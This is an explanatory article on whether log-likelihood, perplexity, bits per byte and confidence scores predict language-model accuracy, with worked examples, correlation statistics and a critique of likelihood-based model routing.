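# Log-likelihood and perplexity as predictors of how well language models perform tasks

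## What do log-likelihood and perplexity measure, and on which text?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. The probability it gives to a whole document is the product of the probabilities it gives to what actually comes next at each step. Log-likelihood and perplexity are two ways of expressing this number. Researchers use both to compare how well models predict text, and the better predictor is the model that gives real text a higher probability.

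They also use both as a stand-in for accuracy, the share of a task's questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy is often slow or expensive to measure because someone has to collect questions, write down the right answers, run the model, and decide whether each response is correct. A model computes probabilities whenever it runs. But "perplexity" and "likelihood" can refer to scores on quite different texts, and a score on one text may have little to do with a score on another.

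### How a token gets its probability

Models work with tokens, which are pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries or more. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

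p(w) = exp(logit of w) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. To score an existing text, software looks up the probability the model gave to each token in the text, even if the model would have picked a different one. Scoring takes much less computation than generation because a single run of the model yields its predictions for every position in the text, as *Lessons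 from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains.

### A five-token example

Suppose a model gives the tokens of "The cat sat down." these probabilities. Each is conditional on the tokens before it, and the first is conditional only on a marker for the beginning of a text.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
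| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| cat | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| sat | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| down | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The product of the five probabilities is 0.001, so the model gives this sentence one chance in a thousand. For a text of any length the product becomes absurdly small, which is why people add logarithms instead. With n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the four standard quantities are:

- Log-likelihood: LL = ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁). Here it is −6.91.
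- Average log-likelihood: LL ÷ n. Here it is −1.38.
- Cross-entropy loss: −LL ÷ n. Here it is 1.38.
- Perplexity: exp(−LL ÷ n). Here it is 3.98.

The loss is averaged over tokens because each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so without averaging, long texts would score worse than short ones simply because of their length. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. Here the "correct" distribution puts all its weight on the token that really came next, so the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, consists of adjusting the network to reduce this loss.

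A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a perplexity of k, so a perplexity of 3.98 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. It would not necessarily guess right a quarter of the time, because accuracy can differ from the inverse of perplexity. Suppose two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A forecaster who knows these odds has a perplexity of 1.38, whose inverse is 0.72, but is right 90% of the time by always naming the likelier outcome.

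Averages of logarithms also give a lot of weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability. The word "cat" alone accounts for 43% of the loss above. If the model had given it a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, with the other four tokens unchanged, the perplexity of the sentence would have risen from 4.0 to 6.3. The model's most likely word at that position could have been the same in both cases.

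If the text and tokenizer are fixed, all four quantities rank models in the same order, except that a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss and a lower perplexity. The choice among them therefore rarely matters, although the choice of tokenizer does.

### Bits per byte

Two models with different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, and "per token" then means something different for each. Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long. (A byte is the basic unit of computer storage; an unaccented English letter takes up one.)

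| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Total loss in bits | 721 | 692 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B predicts the text better than model A, even though B's perplexity is much higher. Its total loss is smaller, so it gives the text as a whole a higher probability. A has the lower perplexity only because it splits the text into more tokens, which lowers its average loss per token.

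Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by something that belongs to the text:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) gives the reasoning behind the conversion. A model's total information for a test text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the text, and this total is the same whether it is then averaged over words or over bytes. So a perplexity reported without its tokenizer is not much use for comparing models from different developers.

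Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although Biderman and colleagues and many others describe it as independent of tokenization. They considered untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. If the measure were independent of the tokenizer, these models would all score the same, but they don't. A bigger vocabulary raises the bits per token, since there are more tokens to choose among, and lowers the number of tokens per byte, since each token covers more text. The two effects don't cancel, and on English web text the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. With two published tokenizers that both have vocabularies of 200,000, untrained models differ by 0.88 bits per byte, which is more than model A's total score above.

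Developers build the tokenizer from data too. Common strings become single tokens, so even a model that assigns equal probability to every token favors common text. Bits per byte is still a fair way to compare how many bits different models, together with their tokenizers, need to encode a text, but it doesn't isolate what the network has learned.

Neither perplexity nor bits per byte is reliable for comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares fifty small models, one for each pairing of ten languages with five vocabulary sizes. The smallest vocabularies had the best perplexity in every language, because they produce more tokens to average over. Chinese had the worst bits per byte every time, because it takes fewer bytes to express the same content. Khmer benefits from using more bytes, about three per character. For comparisons across languages, the paper recommends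 the total loss on translations of the same sentences, without dividing by tokens or bytes. Bits per byte is fine for comparisons on one text in one language.

### Three texts to score

We still have to choose which of three candidate texts to score. An example question from Jurafsky and Martin, "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", shows how they differ.

C and D are two invented models with the same tokenizer, in which each first name and surname is one token. After the question, C gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.60 and "Charles" 0.30. It then gives "Wallace" 0.95 after "Alfred", and "Darwin" 0.90 after "Charles". D gives "Charles" 0.50 and "Alfred" 0.20, and gives "Darwin" 0.90 after "Charles". With greedy decoding, C wrongly answers "Alfred Wallace" and D correctly answers "Charles Darwin". C predicts the text of an encyclopedia page about the Danube slightly better than D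 does. The table shows average log-likelihoods, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

| What one measures | Model C | Model D | Needs labels? | Needs generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text (the Danube page) | −2.20 | −2.40 | No | No |
| Correct answer ("Charles Darwin") | −0.65 | −0.40 | Yes | No |
| Model's own response | −0.28 | −0.40 | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on this question | 0 | 1 | Yes | Usually |

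"Labels" here means known correct answers. The numbers were chosen to make the scores disagree, and a single question proves nothing about any of the scores. The Danube page has nothing to do with Darwin. The correct answer has a low likelihood under C because C gives another name a higher likelihood. C's own response has a high likelihood because C is confident, but that is informative only to the extent that C's confidence is higher when it is right, a property called calibration.

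Perplexity on general text is the traditional measure. The text must be held out of the training data, or the score will partly reflect memorization. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is typical. It contains 18,523 documents from sources that include web pages, books, Reddit, computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Assembling such a set doesn't require writing any questions. Software usually cuts documents that are too long for a model into separate chunks, and Biderman and colleagues note that this favors models that can take longer chunks, since they make fewer predictions with little or no preceding text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, adds that very common strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte and hide differences on everything else.

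Reference likelihood is the likelihood of a known correct answer, given the question. One computes it by running the model once on the question followed by the answer and adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens only. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using reference likelihood to choose training data for the open model of the same name. It reports that small models trained for quick experiments score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The developers therefore compared these models by bits per byte on the correct or human-written answers.

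A correct answer can take many forms, but reference likelihood scores only one of them. A model that would have written "It was Darwin" is correct, but may give a low probability to the exact string "Charles Darwin". Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models, because the same idea can be expressed in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two expressions match are themselves language models.

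Own-response likelihood is the average log-likelihood a model gives to the response it has just generated. *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline for routing, which means choosing which of several models should handle a task. The measure needs no correct answers, which makes it attractive for a new task where nobody has written any, but every candidate model has to answer the questions before anyone can compare them. The models are also scored on different strings, which can differ in length, style and content, whereas scoring on general text or a reference answer uses the same string for every model. Converting to bits per byte removes the token count from the denominator, but the models are still scored on different texts.

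All three scores also require log-probabilities, which many companies that offer models over the internet don't provide, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

A paper can report several of these measures together. *The COUNT* (2026), a paper on adding stored counts of word sequences to language models, reports the average loss on 11 sources of general text, the average bits per byte of the correct answers in 74 task set-ups, and the average accuracy on the 41 of those set-ups that are multiple-choice. The paper's names for the first two are "LM validation loss" and "task loss", so "loss went down" could refer to either.

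### Does the score put models in the right order?

A developer choosing between two training recipes, or a company choosing which model to use, needs to know which one is better at the task. For most practical purposes, then, a likelihood score is good enough if it ranks models in the same order as accuracy would, even if its value doesn't equal the accuracy.

Evaluators also have to choose how to measure accuracy. For short factual answers, they can use string matching to compare the response with a reference. For summaries and other long responses, Shnitzer and colleagues score how closely the response matches a reference and count it as correct if the score passes a threshold. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often skip generation and treat the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer.

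The type of model being compared also matters. A base model has only been pretrained. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, and Jurafsky and Martin divide this into two stages. Instruction tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, but on examples of requests with good responses. Preference alignment has a different objective, which is to make the responses people prefer more likely, and it often uses reinforcement learning. After both stages, a model may no longer predict web pages well, but that may not make it worse at tasks.

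Three statistics measure how well a score and accuracy agree across a set of models. All run from −1 to 1. Suppose four models have these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood | Rank by accuracy | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80% | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 70% | −0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 60% | −0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 40% | −1.0 | 4 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line; here it is 0.90. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models; here that gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau compares pairs of models. Of the six possible pairs, the score puts five in the right order and one (X and Y) in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If loss or perplexity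 is used instead of log-likelihood, the signs flip, and a strong negative correlation is the good result.

Pearson's correlation can be high even when a score ranks the best models in the wrong order. Suppose four models have accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60% and 10%, and log-likelihoods of −0.7, −0.6, −0.5 and −3.0. Log-likelihood ranks the top three models in reverse, but Pearson's correlation is 0.94 because the fourth model is far below the others on both measures. Spearman's rho is 0.2 and Kendall's tau is 0. A high correlation across models of very different quality is therefore weak evidence that a score can choose among the better ones.

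Rank correlations have a limitation too, since they don't distinguish a mistake at the top of the ranking from one in the middle. In the first table the mistake is in the middle, so the top-scoring model is still W, the most accurate one. If the score had swapped W and X instead, rho and tau would be the same, but the top-scoring model would be ten points less accurate than W.

The range of models also matters in real data. Schaeffer and Koyejo took models from an experiment that trained one network design on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, and computed bits per byte on the benchmarks' own problems and reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the Pearson correlation with the benchmark score was −0.30, so bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, it was +0.02. The models were fairly similar, and differences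 in their scores were only 1.2 to 2.4 times as large as the noise between repeated runs, so no measure could have ordered them very well. But developers would most like an easily computed substitute for accuracy when they are comparing similar models.

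## Why might the probability a model gives its own answer reflect its accuracy?

The likelihood a model assigns to its own answer can track accuracy only if more confident models tend to be right more often, which the definition of the score does not guarantee.

### What the score measures

Take one question, and write p(y) for the probability the model gives to a complete response y. Sampling at temperature 1 means drawing each token in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Response y therefore comes up with probability p(y), and when it does, its log-likelihood is ln p(y). Averaging over everything the model might have written gives:

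expected log-likelihood = Σ p(y) ln p(y) = −H(p)

H, the entropy of the distribution, measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one response has all the probability, and ln k when k responses share it equally.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its expected log-likelihood is −0.80. The model will be right 70% of the time if the first answer is correct, but only 10% of the time if the third is. The expected log-likelihood is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include which answer is correct.

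A model can raise the likelihood of its own responses by concentrating its probability on any text. To raise its expected log-likelihood on text that somebody else wrote, it has to bring its distribution p closer to q, the distribution of that text. This expected log-likelihood is Σ q(y) ln p(y), which equals −H(q) − KL(q‖p). The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

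In the extreme case, a model answers "Paris" to every question with probability 1. Its answers have a log-likelihood of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the best possible values, but on a quiz about the capitals of 100 countries it gets only one question right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model's greedy outputs can approach these values even when every output is wrong.

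### From confidence to accuracy

The missing step is calibration. Let c be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it returns. If the model is calibrated, then among all its answers with confidence c, a share c are right. Averaging over the questions in a task gives:

accuracy = average of P(correct | c) = average of c

If two models are both calibrated on a task, the one with the higher mean confidence is more accurate, so we can compare their accuracy without an answer key.

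Some evidence supports this assumption for short answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models were well calibrated when choosing among explicit options, and *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) builds on their work. Post-training can change this calibration, and the size of the change may differ between models.

However, the argument is about the average probability, whereas own-response likelihood is an average of logarithms. Suppose one model gives all its answers a probability of 0.80, and another gives 0.99 to four-fifths of its answers and 0.25 to the rest. If both are perfectly calibrated, their accuracies are 80% and 84%, but their average log-likelihoods are −0.22 and −0.29, so the more accurate model gets the worse score. Comparisons of models on short answers that rely on calibration should therefore average the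 probabilities, not their logarithms.

Perfect calibration is more than a ranking needs. Write each model's mean confidence as its accuracy plus its overconfidence. Confidence then puts two models in the right order as long as the less accurate one isn't more overconfident by a margin bigger than the gap in accuracy. Here is a case where it is, with one-token answers and the same confidence on every question:

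| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 70% | 72% | 2 points | −0.33 |
| Model F | 60% | 95% | 35 points | −0.05 |

Model E is 10 points more accurate than Model F, but F is more overconfident by 33 points, so F has the higher mean confidence and log-likelihood. Confidence can still rank miscalibrated models correctly if they are miscalibrated to the same degree. If both models had been overconfident by 20 points, their mean confidences would have been 90% for E and 80% for F, which would have ranked them correctly.

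In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing classifiers in twelve languages, four of the classifiers had accuracies of 61.2%, 77.3%, 93.8% and 96.6%, and mean confidences of 59.5%, 84.7%, 94.1% and 97.7%, respectively. The second was overconfident by 7 points and the first was slightly underconfident, but ranking the four by confidence gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This was a fairly easy case, since most of the gaps in accuracy were large and the classifiers were choosing from a fixed set of options.

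A model's confidence scores can be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that a model giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores carry no information about individual answers. Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

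This lack of discrimination doesn't matter for comparing models, because the mean confidence still equals the accuracy. But choosing the best of several responses from one model depends only on discrimination. Halving every confidence would ruin the model's calibration without changing which response ranks first. Evidence that a score works for one of these purposes is therefore not evidence that it works for the other.

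### Many wordings, one answer

The argument from calibration assumes that an answer is a single string, but in free text the same answer can be worded in different ways, and its probability is split among them.

Suppose two models answer the earlier question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The first gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.4, "Darwin" 0.3, "It was Darwin" 0.2 and "Alfred Wallace" 0.1. The second gives "Charles Darwin" 0.6 and "Alfred Wallace" 0.4. The first model puts 90% of its probability on Darwin and the second only 60%, but the second gives its top response a higher likelihood. The second also looks surer when entropy is calculated over strings, at 0.97 bits compared with 1.85 for the first. When entropy is calculated over meanings, the first looks surer, at 0.47 bits compared with 0.97 for the second.

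The second calculation is called semantic entropy. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. With five samples, the result ranges from 0 bits when all five agree to 2.32 bits when no two do. This is closer to the confidence that the calibration argument depends on, but it requires several responses per question and a way to decide which ones mean the same thing.

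Code has the same problem, since many programs do the same job. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, sampled programs from OpenAI's Codex, ran each one on a test input, and picked a program whose output matched the most others. This beat picking the most likely program on all three of their datasets. On database queries, however, picking the most likely program among those that ran worked even better.

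Step-by-step reasoning makes the problem worse, because most of the tokens in the response belong to the reasoning rather than the answer. The probability that a model answers "42" is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that ends in 42, and the likelihood of any one chain is a poor estimate of that sum. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, estimates the sum directly from samples. If 7 of 10 sampled responses end in 42, the estimate is 0.7.

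### Length and repetition

Total log-likelihood penalizes long responses, as it does any long text. The usual remedy is again to divide by the number of tokens, which for responses is called length normalization.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, compared total and normalized log-likelihood on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They reported AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Total likelihood had an AUC of 0.40 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.41 for GPT-3, while normalized likelihood had 0.50 and 0.42. None of these scores beats guessing, but TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for likelihood, because a good predictor of human text should assign high probability to popular falsehoods.

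Dividing by length creates a new problem because a model can raise its average by adding tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose a 10-token answer has an average log-likelihood of −0.5. Adding 30 tokens of boilerplate, each with a probability of 0.98, raises the average to −0.14 and lowers the perplexity from 1.65 to 1.15 without improving the answer.

Repetition is the most predictable kind of padding, since a phrase that has already appeared twice is easy to predict a third time. Shi and colleagues found that choosing programs by average log-likelihood gave worse results the more samples they drew, because the average favored programs with needless repetition and a bigger pool was more likely to contain one. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, likewise found that repeated spans lower perplexity, that short texts tend to have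 higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation alone can change the score a lot.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, give some examples from their study of ways to push a model toward a topic, in this case carrots:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot," over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as food | 5.15 |
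| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency, as rated by a large language model. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. They measured perplexity with a separate model, not the one that wrote the text, and several of their methods made models repeat themselves more than usual. But the same mechanism applies when a model scores its own text, and in that case the model's probabilities also help determine what it writes.

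### Decoding changes the score

The entropy formula holds for sampling at temperature 1. Software often samples at a lower temperature, dividing the logits by a number below one before applying softmax, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) notes that the score is then the average log-probability of the top token at each step.

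Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, shows how much decoding settings affect log-likelihood. The expected log-likelihood of the next word is −1.21 at temperature 1, −1.02 at temperature 0.5, and −0.81 with greedy decoding. If the software reports probabilities after applying the temperature, the figure at temperature 0.5 becomes −0.93. The model is the same in every case, so a comparison between models is only meaningful if all of them used the same decoding settings and the same convention for reporting probabilities.

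The effect can outweigh everything else. In *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, Parupudi (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer 99 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.1. The low-temperature response had the lower perplexity all 99 times. This is unsurprising, because lowering the temperature leads to more probable tokens, but it means Parupudi couldn't use perplexity to tell which responses were better.

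### Scores that use the whole distribution

Log-likelihood uses only the probability of the token that the model chose. Parupudi gives the example of a chosen token with a probability of 0.4. Perplexity is the same whether the runner-up has a probability of 0.1 or 0.39, which would make it almost as likely as the chosen token.

Several alternatives also use the rest of the distribution. Each gives a number for every position in the response, and the simplest versions average these numbers. V is the vocabulary size.

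| Score | Value at one position | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | ln p(chosen token) | – |
| Negative entropy | Σ p ln p, over the vocabulary | Counts the alternatives, in proportion to their probability |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ ln(V·p), over the vocabulary | Counts every token equally, however unlikely |
| Top-k confidence | −(1/k) Σ ln p, over the k likeliest tokens | Does the same for the main candidates only |

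Negative entropy is the expected value of the log-likelihood at that position, so it measures the same thing without depending on which token was drawn. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced self-certainty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one. It depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. Top-k confidence is high when the probabilities in the sum are low. This still indicates confidence, because if one token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 must have very little, and their logarithms dominate the average.

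Suppose two distributions over a four-word vocabulary both give the top word a probability of 0.90. In the first, the other words have probabilities of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. In the second, they share the remaining 0.10 equally. If the model picks the top word, the log-likelihood is −0.11 in both cases. Negative entropy differs slightly (−0.36 and −0.43), and self-certainty differs more (2.15 and 1.19).

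None of these formulas uses the correct answer either, so only experiments can show whether the extra information helps. Most tests use best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a question from one model and keeps the one with the highest score. Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on recent mathematics problems. Self-certainty was the only score for which accuracy kept improving as N rose to 32 and 64. With the other scores, accuracy leveled off or fell after 16. The other scores also favored longer responses. Perplexity in particular favored responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

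Self-certainty still did worse than majority voting on problems with definite answers. On the MATH benchmark with 64 samples, it reached 56.7% accuracy and voting reached 63.4%. Giving more votes to responses with higher self-certainty raised voting's accuracy to 64.1%, so self-certainty added a little information beyond the vote.

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Compare to Correct*. These are the accuracies they found, in percent, for the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B with 32 responses per problem. AIME24 and HMMT25 are mathematics contests, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

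| Method | AIME24 | HMMT25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 36.0 | 23.0 | 30.7 |
| Highest self-certainty | 60.7 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Highest DeepConf score | 62.0 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 27.0 | 29.9 |

Perplexity and self-certainty differ by 25 points on AIME24, even though both come from the same probabilities for the same responses. Voting is far ahead on AIME24 but not on the other two benchmarks, though the differences between voting and the newer scores on HMMT25 are within the margins of error. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty to individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses. In several tests on Qwen and Llama models, this equaled or beat voting for a similar number of tokens.

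DeepConf, introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), averages token confidence over overlapping stretches of the reasoning. One version scores the response by its least confident stretch, on the theory that a sharp drop in confidence leads to later errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, gives a different explanation for why this version works. A longer response has more chances to include a low-confidence stretch, so the score partly measures length, and shorter responses are more often correct.

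Mallappa sampled 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. The DeepConf confidence score had an AUC of 0.59 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other, while preferring shorter responses gave 0.72 and 0.64. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, the AUC was 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. The study tested only one small model, and only 31 problems on the first benchmark had both right and wrong responses to compare. Still, a confidence score should have to predict correctness better than response length does before anyone claims that it detects correctness.

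### Why this doesn't carry over to different models

All of these tests compare one model's responses to one question. The responses share a tokenizer, a vocabulary, decoding settings and a difficulty level. They also share the model's miscalibration, so if the model is overconfident in a consistent way, the ranking of the responses doesn't change. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, argue that for models that handle both images and text, samples from one model are calibrated relative to each other, but samples from different models may not be. They found that using confidence to choose among different models' responses could beat the best single model, but the results depended heavily on the models, the dataset and the prompt.

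The shared factors vary between models, and that variation can be mistaken for a difference in quality. *PICE* (2025), which describes a system that combines several small models, reports that Llama3-8B had higher perplexity than Qwen2.5-7B on every query, regardless of how good the responses were, so choosing by perplexity would have meant choosing Qwen every time. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes raw perplexity as specific to the model and the domain, and converts it to a score from 0 to 10. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read, but it can't make two models comparable unless each model's scores have been checked against correct answers.

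The scores that use the whole distribution have this problem too. Self-certainty averages over the entire vocabulary, so its scale differs between models with different vocabularies. Which score works best also varies by model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used confidence in a quick answer to decide whether a model should reason at length (*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*). Perplexity worked well for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3-32B, asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability of "true" worked better. No score worked consistently for Qwen3-8B.

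One way to reduce the problem is to have every model score every response and average the scores, so that an overconfident model's score for its own response doesn't decide the result alone. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) reports that this worked better than self-scoring for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. However, each response must be scored once per model, and the average is no longer the likelihood a model gives its own response.

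Models from the same family aren't necessarily safer to compare. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) reports that four Llama 3 models gave similar perplexities, between 1.4 and 2.0, to the same set of reasoning texts, and treats this as support for comparing them. But a perplexity of 2.0 corresponds to about twice the loss of 1.4, which is a large difference if the models are close in accuracy. The largest model also wrote all the texts, so the test doesn't show what happens when each model scores text it wrote itself.

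Using more questions averages out the luck in individual responses, but if a model is overconfident on nearly everything it writes, its average confidence will still be too high.

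## How well does own-response likelihood pick the best model for a task?

How well own-response likelihood ranks real models depends on how much they differ in overconfidence. Shnitzer and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, using the score as a baseline for their routing method. They had 18 open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, each answer the questions in 29 datasets from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. For each dataset, they chose the model whose responses had the highest average log-likelihood.

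All 29 datasets have short answers. Fourteen ask for one of two labels, nine are multiple-choice, three have more than two labels, and three want a single word. These are the averages over the datasets:

| Rule for choosing | Accuracy of chosen model | Pearson | Spearman | Rank of chosen model (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-response likelihood | 68.4% | 0.714 | 0.459 | 6.5 |
| Always Llama 2 70B | 68.8% | – | – | 6.1 |
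| Best practical router | 69.4% | 0.727 | 0.492 | 5.3 |
| Perfect choice | 77.3% | – | – | 1.0 |

The correlations are between the models' scores and their accuracies. Llama 2 70B had the highest average accuracy of the 18 models. The router uses labeled results from the other 28 datasets to predict, from the questions alone, which model will do well.

### Does the score "perform well"?

Shnitzer and colleagues write that log-likelihood "also performs well", and it does compared with picking a model at random. The 18 models they list have a mean accuracy of 59.3%, which is what a random pick would get on average. Choosing by likelihood did 9 points better than that, and a perfect choice would have done 18 points better, so likelihood achieved about half of the possible gain without using any labels.

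But always using Llama 2 70B did just as well. This comparison is a little unfair to likelihood, because Shnitzer and colleagues identified Llama 2 70B as the best model from labeled results on the same 29 datasets. However, it was also one of the two largest models in the pool. The other, its chat version, averaged 68.7%. Someone who had picked the biggest model would have matched the likelihood score without using any labels or running the other 16 models.

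The differences at the top of the table are too small to mean much. Eleven of the datasets have 40 questions each, so one question changes such a dataset's score by 2.5 points and the overall average by 0.09. Five more correct answers on these small datasets would have closed the gap between likelihood and Llama 2 70B, and twelve would have closed the gap between likelihood and the router. It's safest to treat all three as tied, and all three score well below a perfect choice of model.

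The Pearson correlation of 0.71 is higher than the Spearman correlation of 0.46, probably because the models' average accuracy ranges widely, from 45% to 69%, and a few weak models can inflate Pearson's correlation. The rank of the chosen model also suggests a moderate relationship, since it averaged 6.5 and a random pick would average 9.5. Some of the mismatch must come from noise in the measured accuracies, though. With 40 questions, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a score that ranked the models perfectly by true accuracy wouldn't match their measured order.

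The likelihood rule chose Llama 2 70B on only about 3 of the 29 datasets, so it reached nearly the same average accuracy mostly by choosing other models. This suggests combining the two rules by using the strongest general model by default and switching only when another model's likelihood is much higher. The best router had a default of this kind and chose Llama 2 70B 48% of the time. Shnitzer and colleagues don't report results for the likelihood rule with such a default, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

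### Choosing a model for each input

Shnitzer and colleagues also tested the score on MixInstruct, a collection of instructions for assistants to follow. They chose among 11 models for each of 5,000 test instructions. Most instructions have no simple right or wrong answer, so they used three automatic metrics that compare a response with a reference. Higher values are better on all three.

| Rule for choosing | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT |
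|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.36 | −3.76 | −0.77 |
| Own-response likelihood | 65.83 | −4.12 | −0.96 |
| Always Vicuna | 69.60 | −3.44 | −0.61 |
| Always Open-Assistant | 74.68 | −3.45 | −0.39 |
| Perfect choice | 77.67 | −2.87 | −0.15 |

Choosing by likelihood was worse than choosing at random on every metric, and much worse than always using Open-Assistant.

Shnitzer and colleagues don't explain the contrast with HELM, but one possible reason is that the HELM scores were averaged over whole datasets, which removes a lot of noise. Suppose one model's responses have a log-likelihood 0.1 higher than another's on average, and individual responses vary around each model's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first model then has the higher score on a single question only about 56% of the time, but its average over 100 questions is higher about 92% of the time.

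But noise can't be the whole explanation, because a score made of pure noise would do as well as a random choice. This one did worse, so it must have favored worse responses. Averaging wouldn't fix that. If the first model in the example is the worse one, averaging over 100 questions makes the wrong choice almost certain.

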